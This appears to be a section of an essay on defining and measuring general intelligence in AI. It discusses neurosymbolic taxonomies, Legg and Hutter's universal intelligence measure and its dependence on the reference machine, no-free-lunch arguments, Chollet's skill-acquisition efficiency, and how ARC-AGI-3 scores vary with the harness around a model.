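| What is being classified | Explicit expressions? | Rules applied to them? | Who wrote the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B completing "chair cloud": the network alone | Only the prompt; the variables are implicit | Approximately | Nobody; they came from training |
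| Astra writing and running a maze solver: the model, its software and the computer that runs the code | Yes | Yes, exactly | Astra wrote the solver; people designed the programming language |
| AlphaGo: a search program that asks a network for guesses | Yes, moves and positions | Yes, exactly | People, except for the guesses |
| An LLM with a Lean checker: both together | Yes, the proof | Yes, during checking | People wrote Lean's logic; the LLM wrote the proof |

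Only AlphaGo comes close to meeting all three criteria in the way that the General Problem Solver did, and even its skill depends heavily on what its network learned. If someone removed the network, the search would still play legal Go, but badly. Removing Lean from the last system would have almost the opposite effect, since the LLM could write the same proof but nobody would have a guarantee that it was valid. (The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the LLM has translated the original problem wrongly, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.)

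The computer scientist Henry Kautz has proposed six types of neurosymbolic system, sorted by how the neural and symbolic parts connect. Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) lists AlphaGo as an example of Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic system with a neural subroutine. Neuro[Symbolic] is a neural system with a symbolic subroutine. Astra with its solvers seems to be of this type, and an LLM that calls Lean while it works probably is too. If Lean only receives the finished proof, the pair looks more like Neuro | Symbolic, in which a network produces input for a separate symbolic reasoner.

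Kautz's types are useful for describing how a product is put together, but they don't show who wrote the rules. The first type is a network that takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output, which the Arizona slides describe as the current approach to language processing. That includes an ordinary LLM with no tools, such as GPT-4 on its own. If every type on the list counts as neurosymbolic, calling a system neurosymbolic hardly distinguishes it from an LLM.

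### Has neurosymbolic AI won?

Gary Marcus thinks that tool-using models have proved him right. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* says that neurosymbolic AI is "quietly winning" and that people who tried to suppress the idea ended up vindicating it. In a post reproduced on traeai, Marcus writes that he had argued since 2018 that deep learning would need a neurosymbolic supplement. He calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, "absolute vindication", and also cites code interpreters, tool use and symbolic harnesses.

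Developers have given their best models access to software that follows rules exactly, and the models do better on many tasks with it. So far, larger networks have not made such software unnecessary.

The obvious reply is that the network learned to write and use the symbols itself. Nobody gave Astra rules about guards and patrols. It worked them out by playing, then put them into code. This seriously undermines the view that people would have to write the knowledge down, as Doug Lenat's team did for Cyc. It is less of a problem for Marcus's claim about a supplement, which doesn't specify who has to write the symbols. People built the programming language and the computer that runs it, but neither contains any knowledge of mazes.

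Marcus's word "need" is harder to defend. Showing that a system needs a tool requires testing it without the tool. Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning, apparently without being able to run code. If so, it didn't need a code interpreter for those games, but they are small and have fixed rules, and longer or messier problems may be different.

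Marcus could answer that the network must have been using symbols internally. Yang and colleagues give him some support, because they think their results partly vindicate the old claim that human-like reasoning requires some form of symbol processing. But they also think the results count against the claim that symbol processing must be innate, citing Marcus's 2001 book as an example of that claim. Marcus's answer would also make his prediction very hard to refute, especially since he told Scientific American that neurosymbolic AI covers "a very large universe".

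A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter argues that Claude Code shouldn't count as neurosymbolic at all, because its symbolic parts only stop bad code from reaching the user after a very wasteful process of generating it. Even if that is accurate, a filter that applies exact rules is still a symbolic part of the product. The objection works better against the claim that the symbolic parts find the answer, and the same objection could be made about Lean.

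In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the approach a starting point and says that Claude Code is "obviously not AGI". He discusses a neurosymbolic model built for one purpose and writes that he would prefer a general system that could work out what each occasion requires. Astra did this to a modest extent when it wrote different solvers for different games.

Leslie Kaelbling, the MIT roboticist, told Scientific American that arguing over which side is right is a distraction and that people should use whatever works. That is sensible advice for building robots, but anyone who wants the definition of AGI to require symbols has to choose a criterion, because different criteria classify the same machine differently. If the definition requires explicit expressions and exact rules, Astra could qualify when it can run code but not when it can't, even though the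 network is identical. If the definition requires rules written by people, Astra's solvers don't count, while AlphaGo, which can only play Go, meets the requirement.

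## Measuring generality without using humans as the standard

The ability-based definitions considered so far use tasks from human life, so they exclude anything a machine can do that people can't, and people count as general almost by definition. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter, who defined the formal agent AIXI, tried to avoid this by including every task a computer could set.

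### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To make this precise, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the player gets a reward for being right. A player who always guesses "one" is right half the time, compared with a third of the time for a player who picks at random, equally among zero, one and two.

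The universal intelligence of an agent is a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay a total reward of more than 1.
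- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. If a right guess in round *k* of the coin game pays 2^(−k), always guessing "one" has a value of 0.5 and guessing at random has a value of about 0.33.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. This length is called its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

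There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test asks for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one, which would be marked wrong.

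Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, which is different from difficulty. An environment could have thousands of rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent did. Difficulty affects their measure through the rewards that agents earn.

Specialized systems do badly on this measure. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations. It would play chess badly but exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

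Legg and Hutter's definition seems to favour no architecture because it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". The agent could be a neural network, a set of rules or a person pressing buttons. The definition doesn't favour people either. Legg and Hutter suspected that a person might score fairly low compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in information from human senses.

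This neutrality extends to lookup tables. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, under a version of the measure that gives distant rewards very little weight, an ordinary program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for enough early steps, whatever it does afterward. Anyone who denies that Block's table of conversations is intelligent has the same reason to deny that a high Υ is enough for intelligence.

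Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, Υ, exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter thought a definition could still be useful without such a test. They pointed out that mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

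### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language has a built-in command for chess, a chess program can be a single word. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

They argue that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other if it first receives a suitable translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. If the shortest description of something is a million bits long, another 100 bits make little difference.

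The trouble is that the weights are powers of two, so adding 10 bits to K divides an environment's weight by 1,024, and adding 100 bits divides it by about 10³⁰. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a word game. Agent A solves the maze and fails at the word game, and agent B does the reverse.

| | K on machine 1 | K on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
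| Word game | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, the scores are

Υ(A) = 2⁻¹ × 1 + 2⁻⁵ × 0 = 0.5

Υ(B) = 2⁻¹ × 0 + 2⁻⁵ × 1 = 0.03125

On machine 2, A scores 0.03125 and B scores 0.5. A goes from sixteen times as intelligent as B to one sixteenth as intelligent, although neither agent has changed. The full measure would add scores from other environments, but the order would still reverse if A and B did equally well in those.

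The measure does not depend on what is inside an agent, but it gives more weight to problems that have short descriptions on the reference machine. An LLM will tend to benefit if exchanges of text have short descriptions, and a program like the General Problem Solver might benefit if logic puzzles do.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

The toy case changes the order of two agents. Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can do far worse. Choosing a reference machine also chooses a prior, which is the set of weights that AIXI gives to possible environments before it has any experience. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a "dogmatic prior":

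1. Take any behaviour that a program could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment, "hell", that seems perfectly normal while the agent sticks to this behaviour but pays nothing for ever once the agent departs from it.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives hell almost all the weight.
4. AIXI will then stick to the behaviour for as long as this promises a reward above some small number, ε.

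If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives hell a weight of 1/1.01, or about 99%. If it disobeys the dogma, it can expect a reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, which is less than it expects from obeying. Obeying never produces evidence about hell, because hell looks normal until the agent disobeys. AIXI could therefore spend its whole life predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, while an agent guessing at random would get half of them right.

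Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about the measure:

- For any fixed version of Υ, there is an AIXI, built with a different reference machine, whose score is as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible.
- For any fixed AIXI, there is a version of Υ on which it scores almost 0 and some other agent scores almost 1.
- For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a version of Υ on which it scores almost as high as possible.

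The result about a fixed AIXI has a short proof. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can define an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. We then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

Leike and Hutter show that no agent would rank above any other if we dropped the weights and called one agent more intelligent than another only when it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever two agents would behave differently, someone can define an environment that rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's, so neither can do at least as well everywhere.

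"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Legg-Hutter intelligence as "entirely subjective". This is true if every reference machine is equally acceptable. Once people agree on a machine, every agent has a definite score, so a defender of the measure needs a reason to prefer some machines to others.

Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a principled way to weight universal machines. Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over the machines, based on how easily they can imitate one another, but no such distribution exists.

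People could instead agree on one machine and allow others only if each can imitate the agreed one, and be imitated by it, with a short program. This would exclude some bad choices, such as the machine behind Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior", which makes every action equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, that machine needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate the agreed one. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, its machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the agreed one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of the dogma's description, which is very short for "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that this approach moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine.

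Changing the reference machine can reverse which of two agents is rated more intelligent. The metre is also a convention, but switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer.

Other researchers have tried to repair AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior does less damage if the agent explores. An agent using Thompson sampling, for instance, picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were real. It would sometimes disobey the dogma and discover that nothing terrible happened. This helps the agent but not the measure, since calculating Υ still requires choosing a reference machine. Leike and Hutter also warn that one agent with a long-run guarantee has to explore by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

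Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, we would still need a reason to give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Under their weighting, if a hospital ward takes 1,000 more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, success on the ward counts for 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to make predictions, but it doesn't follow that simple tasks are the most important ones for judging a mind.

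### No free lunch

Some researchers doubt that anything could be general, and they often cite the "no free lunch" theorems. To illustrate these theorems, suppose there are four possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of three inputs and has to predict the fourth. Two labellings always fit what it has seen, one with a 0 for the fourth input and one with a 1. If all 16 labellings are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time, so predicting the more common label so far is no better than predicting the less common one.

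According to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, if every possible problem has the same weight, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data.

The result depends on the equal weights. Suppose instead that "all 0" and "all 1" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 labellings share the remaining half, so each has a probability of 1/28. After three 0s, the probability that the fourth label is also 0 is

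(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/28) = 7/8

Predicting the most common label works well in this setting. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about resemble this setting because they share a lot of structure. The types of pattern neural networks learn easily also fit these problems well. Completely patternless data make up nearly all possible data but are extremely rare in practice.

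Legg and Hutter don't give every environment equal weight either, so the theorem doesn't count against their measure. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, think it does. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they use the theorem to argue that any definition covering everything computable is "not feasible". They also reason that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to cover infinitely many.

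The argument about energy doesn't follow from the theorem. It also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but someone who learns to count can use that skill in a shop, in a kitchen and at work. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite system could do well at everything computable. But Υ is a scale, so an agent that falls far short of the maximum can still score higher than another.

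### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had been making a simpler version of this argument for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him calling AGI "kind of a misnomer" in an earlier talk in Paris. In December 2025 he told a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

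LeCun's favourite example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people don't have enough memory to search many possible sequences of moves. Goldfeder and colleagues later argued that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Hassabis found it more impressive that people had invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

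LeCun also argued from a count of possible tasks. Consider only tasks with a yes-or-no answer. If the input has *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the number of different ways to answer them all is

2^(2ⁿ)

For an input of two bits, this gives the 16 labellings in the example above. For a million bits, it gives about 2^(10^301030). If a brain can store 10¹⁶ bits, it can be in at most 2^(10^16) different states, so it can have at most that many ways of answering. Any realistic estimate of the brain's storage is tiny compared with 10^301030, so people can learn almost none of the possible tasks.

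The calculation is correct, but the same limit applies to every finite system. A data centre that stores 10²⁰ bits can represent at most 2^(10^20) ways of answering, which is also a negligible fraction. A system needs at least 2ⁿ bits of storage to be able to represent every yes-or-no task with an *n*-bit input, so increasing storage from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ bits raises the largest possible *n* only from 53 to 66.

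The calculation doesn't account for how a system uses its storage, so it can't show that a neural network is more general than a symbolic program, or that LeCun's own JEPA is more general than an LLM. If anything, it gives lookup tables an advantage, because a table that stores one answer for each input can represent every possible task of a given size without wasting any storage. But such a table can't work out the answer to an input it hasn't stored. A system generalises well by treating some patterns as much more likely than others, which the calculation doesn't measure.

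Most of the tasks in the count also have no pattern, so a system can only do them by memorising the answers. Recognising a cat in a photograph does involve patterns that a system can learn. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, argues on its blog that functions a computer can compute efficiently have a "sparse compositional" structure, which roughly means they are built from simpler functions with only a few inputs each. If useful tasks are mostly of this type, being unable to learn nearly all the others is a very small limitation.

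Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. By "general", he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and AI foundation models, which include LLMs, as "approximate Turing Machines". (A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.)

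Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general. They use "universal" in Legg and Hutter's sense, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and they think that even if it were, what it could do with unlimited resources would be irrelevant.

Hassabis is right that being able to learn many things differs from already doing everything well, but his condition is very easy to meet. Given enough memory, a 1980s home computer could run any program, including one that tests every possible program in turn until it finds one that fits the data. With unlimited time, this crude method would learn a great deal. Legg and Hutter had already noted that succeeding in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all".

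It is also unclear which architecture Hassabis means when he applies this to an LLM. A network with fixed weights and a limited input can't use unlimited memory. A product that lets the network write and reread files could use much more, and so might a network that a developer keeps enlarging and retraining.

LeCun and Hassabis agree that real systems have limits and that people can learn an impressive range of things. They disagree mainly about whether to call that "general". Even a very crude program can count as general if it has unlimited resources, and no finite system can count as general if it has to master every possible task. It is more useful to compare actual machines by how much they can learn from a limited amount of help.

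### Chollet's definition

François Chollet made this the basis of his definition. According to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Skill alone can be misleading, because developers can buy as much of it as they want with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Chollet's measure has five parts:

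- The scope is the set of tasks.
- Skill is how well the system does a task after training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what the system could have picked up by fitting its training examples.
- Priors are whatever the system already has that helps with the task before training starts.
- Experience is the useful information it gets during training.

If we leave out the averages over tasks and over different courses of training, the measure for one task has roughly this form:

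intelligence ≈ (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems, X and Y, reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult for both, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them do it. X started with 60 units of relevant knowledge and gained 20 from practice, while Y started with 10 and gained 30. X's score is proportional to 1/80 and Y's to 1/40, so Y is twice as intelligent.

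*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that general intelligence then becomes a matter of degree and that researchers could quantify the parts of the ratio in different ways. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Roughly, the more a prior shortens the program that a system still has to find, the more it counts. Like Legg and Hutter's K, these lengths depend on a reference machine, and nobody can calculate them exactly.

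*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, asks what sort of efficiency Chollet means. One speaker calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea. That doubt seems reasonable, since Chen and colleagues' slow chess master would score low on Chollet's measure. The measure is more convincing as an account of what makes intelligence *general*, since a fast learner can take on tasks that nobody planned for.

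Chollet also returns to humans as the standard. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a limited scope, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar prior knowledge. This avoids having to weight every computable environment, but it gives up the independence from humans that Legg and Hutter wanted. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it a contradiction that he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", but it isn't one in ordinary English. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness in every species, but it is still more general than an eye clinic.

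### An LLM, a program and a person learn a card game

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, such as their own Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, partly because speed of adaptation to new tasks provides "a clear metric". The metric is clear only if people agree on when the learning started. They would need to agree on this to compare an LLM, a hand-written program and a person that all play a new card game equally well.

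| | What might count as priors | What might count as experience | What is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | The design of the network, or everything in its weights when the game starts | The rules and a few rounds, or all its training as well | Whether training on much of the internet comes before the test or is part of it |
| Hand-written program | Its rules, facts and search method | Almost none, unless it also learns | Whether the programmer's own practice at the game counts |
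| Person | What evolution built in, or everything they know as an adult | The rules and a few rounds, or a whole lifetime | How much of what evolution built in helps with card games |

If we count experience only from when someone explains the rules, the LLM looks very efficient, because it needed just a page of text and a few rounds. It looks wasteful if we count from the untrained network, because its training included more text about card games than any person could read. The starting point also changes the person's result, since an adult who picks up the game in five minutes may have been playing cards for 30 years.

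Chollet's ratio partly solves this problem. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so counting some training as one rather than the other may leave the total about the same. But the comparison is fair only if the tester starts counting equally far back for each system, and an LLM has no obvious equivalent of birth. An untrained network differs from a newborn baby, whose brain is already the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution counts as training, the baby has had an enormous amount of it, though very little was specific to cards.

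Training text should count toward an LLM's information about a card game only if it helps with playing that game, so the total amount of text isn't the right measure either. A soup recipe should add almost nothing, while a guide to bridge might add a lot. Nobody knows how to add up the useful information across a model's training text. File size is also a poor measure. A model's weights take up far more space than a hand-written card program, but they may contain only general ideas about bluffing and probability, while the program may contain a complete strategy for the game.

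The program is the easiest to judge if its author wrote it specifically for this game. Nearly all its skill then comes from its priors, so it scores very low, which seems right. It is harder to judge if its author wrote it as a general search method years before anyone invented the game. The method helps, but to work out how much of the solution it supplied, someone would have to compare the lengths of the shortest programs that play well with and without it.

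For the same reasons, Chollet's definition works best for comparing similar systems. Researchers can train two copies of a network on the same text with different learning methods and see which needs fewer examples to learn a new task. They can't give a network and a person the same training, but they can choose tasks for which neither has had much preparation, which is the idea behind the games in ARC-AGI-3. Even then, a developer could train a model on similar games, and a tester who saw only the model's score couldn't correct for that practice.

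## Which system is being scored: the model, its software or a group of models

When a language model plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, software has to give it the board, pass its moves to the game and control how much of the earlier play stays in its input. The score depends on this software as well as on the model. Anyone who reports a score therefore has to choose a system boundary, which specifies whether the system evaluated is the model alone or also includes the software around it (the harness), its tools, other models or people who help it.

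An architecture-neutral definition still leaves open which system is being scored. Morris and colleagues grade a "system" and OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", but a model with a calculator and the same model without one are both systems, and one can easily pass a test that the other fails.

### What the games require and how ARC Prize scores them

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 135 games. None has instructions, and each has several levels that get harder. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures, and assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could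 solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls "semi-private" because it has to send them to the companies' servers, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

The score compares the player's number of moves on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for these games, gives the official scorer's formula for a completed level:

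S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A player who matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, one who needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game had only three levels, and a player matched the baseline on level 1 but took twice as many moves on the other two. The score for the game would be

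(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 37.5%

A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished, and the final score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count, not thinking, running code or rereading notes.

The baseline comes from members of the public who played in a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got no instructions, saw each game once and had about 20 minutes for it. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

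This standard is higher than it sounds. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. For the 25 public games, it lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. People who got stuck on a level aren't counted in its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%, so a model could score well below 100% and still do better than a typical person.

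ARC Prize also changed the standard after the launch. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves, and no level could score above 100%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that ARC Prize republished fifteen of the games when it changed the scoring. A difference between a score from March and one from May could therefore come from the agents, the games or the formula.

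### What each harness keeps between moves

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. In the one it calls the Standard harness, each move goes roughly as follows:

1. The software sends the model the current grid as text, a record of earlier play and a short prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."
2. The model reasons about what to do. This reasoning is usually hidden from the user.
3. The model replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
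4. The software carries out the action and saves the reply for the next move, but discards the hidden reasoning.
5. If the record has grown beyond 175,000 characters, the software drops the oldest part.

The last two steps follow OpenAI's description of the official harness in July 2026. If each cell takes up one character, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so the record has room for at most 42 grids. People need about 50 moves for level 6 of a game called vc33. A model could therefore lose access to the start of a level before finishing it, unless it keeps copying what matters into its newest notes.

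In the Provider Adapter harness, the games and actions are the same, but the provider manages the model's memory. The model can still use its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, the provider's software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. ARC Prize's policy is to switch off extra tools, such as running code, unless it declares otherwise.

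ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
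| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard harness at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Higher effort usually cost less, probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves.

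The Provider Adapter added more than 61 points even with the effort set to none, when Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to remember. Remembering that reasoning may therefore not explain why Astra did better. Compaction might explain the gain, or the "none" setting might leave some reasoning in place. We can't separate these possibilities from the table because the two harnesses differ in several ways.

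Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its reasoning in the reply, which the harness keeps. The difference could also be partly luck, since ARC Prize reports only one run at each setting.

### The same models in other software

OpenAI had found the problem with memory two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it considered strong at games, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI examined the attempts and found that the model had to work the game out again at every move because it didn't have access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

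This makes it harder to diagnose a model from its mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded attempts and concluded that GPT-5.5 could think of the right idea but failed to settle on it. In one game it noticed a mirror effect, then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. That could be a weakness of the model, but a player that had forgotten why it rejected its earlier ideas might behave the same way. OpenAI's experiment was on Sol, so it doesn't show which explanation is right for GPT-5.5.

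The most striking jump is for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% at high effort according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). With software from NVIDIA, it completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%, according to NVIDIA's post. News reports said that it had cleared every level, but the post confirms this only for the public games. The software, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), was originally for making programs run faster on graphics chips. It keeps a lasting memory of what the model has tried, and a supervisor steps in when the work stalls.

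NVIDIA says in its subtitle that AVO "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but warns further down that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The warning is right because the runs also used different reasoning effort and different games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result from a much simpler setup, in which Opus 5 could search its logs and write and run code. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

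Good results on the public games are weak evidence, since anyone can study those games. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. As far as their accounts show, neither NVIDIA nor Strands Agents did anything like that, but the private games would be a better test of their systems.

### How the ranking changes

| Model | Software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
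| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two memory settings on | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents | Public | 99.95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

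With ARC Prize's minimal software, Astra scores far higher than Opus 5, which scores far higher than Sol. With any software allowed, Astra and Opus 5 are nearly equal. Quoting 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 would even put Sol ahead of Opus 5, but those scores come from different games as well as different software. It isn't clear how much the difference in games matters. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's results in the official harness fit the first description.

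This kind of mistake has already spread. TNW admits that its early coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Those figures make Astra's score about 13 times Sol's. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a ratio of about 8, which is still a very large improvement.

Safety filters can also be part of the system. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Where possible, each model worked in its own company's software, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex for Astra. Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that filters against dangerous requests held both models back, and that Astra comes first when the three fields where the filters were active are left out. Leaving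 out those fields also changes the test, so the new ranking doesn't show how either model would do in them without its filters. A customer who has to use the filtered product would still want the original ranking.

### A minimal interface or the product as people use it

ARC Prize argues for a minimal interface because people arrive at its testing centre with no preparation for the games and no special equipment, and it thinks a future AGI should succeed under similar conditions. A shared interface also makes it possible to compare companies. If every company brings its own software, the scores partly measure how much work its engineers put into that software.

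The best evidence for this worry comes from a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing only three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with specially engineered software doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. The result also shows that the model could read the grid and play well when the software suited the game, so a score of zero didn't mean it lacked those abilities.

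OpenAI argues that models should be tested with the settings they have in ordinary use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and ChatGPT and Codex both work this way. A test that discards this reasoning puts the model in a condition that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the Duke result doesn't count against it, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about puzzles.

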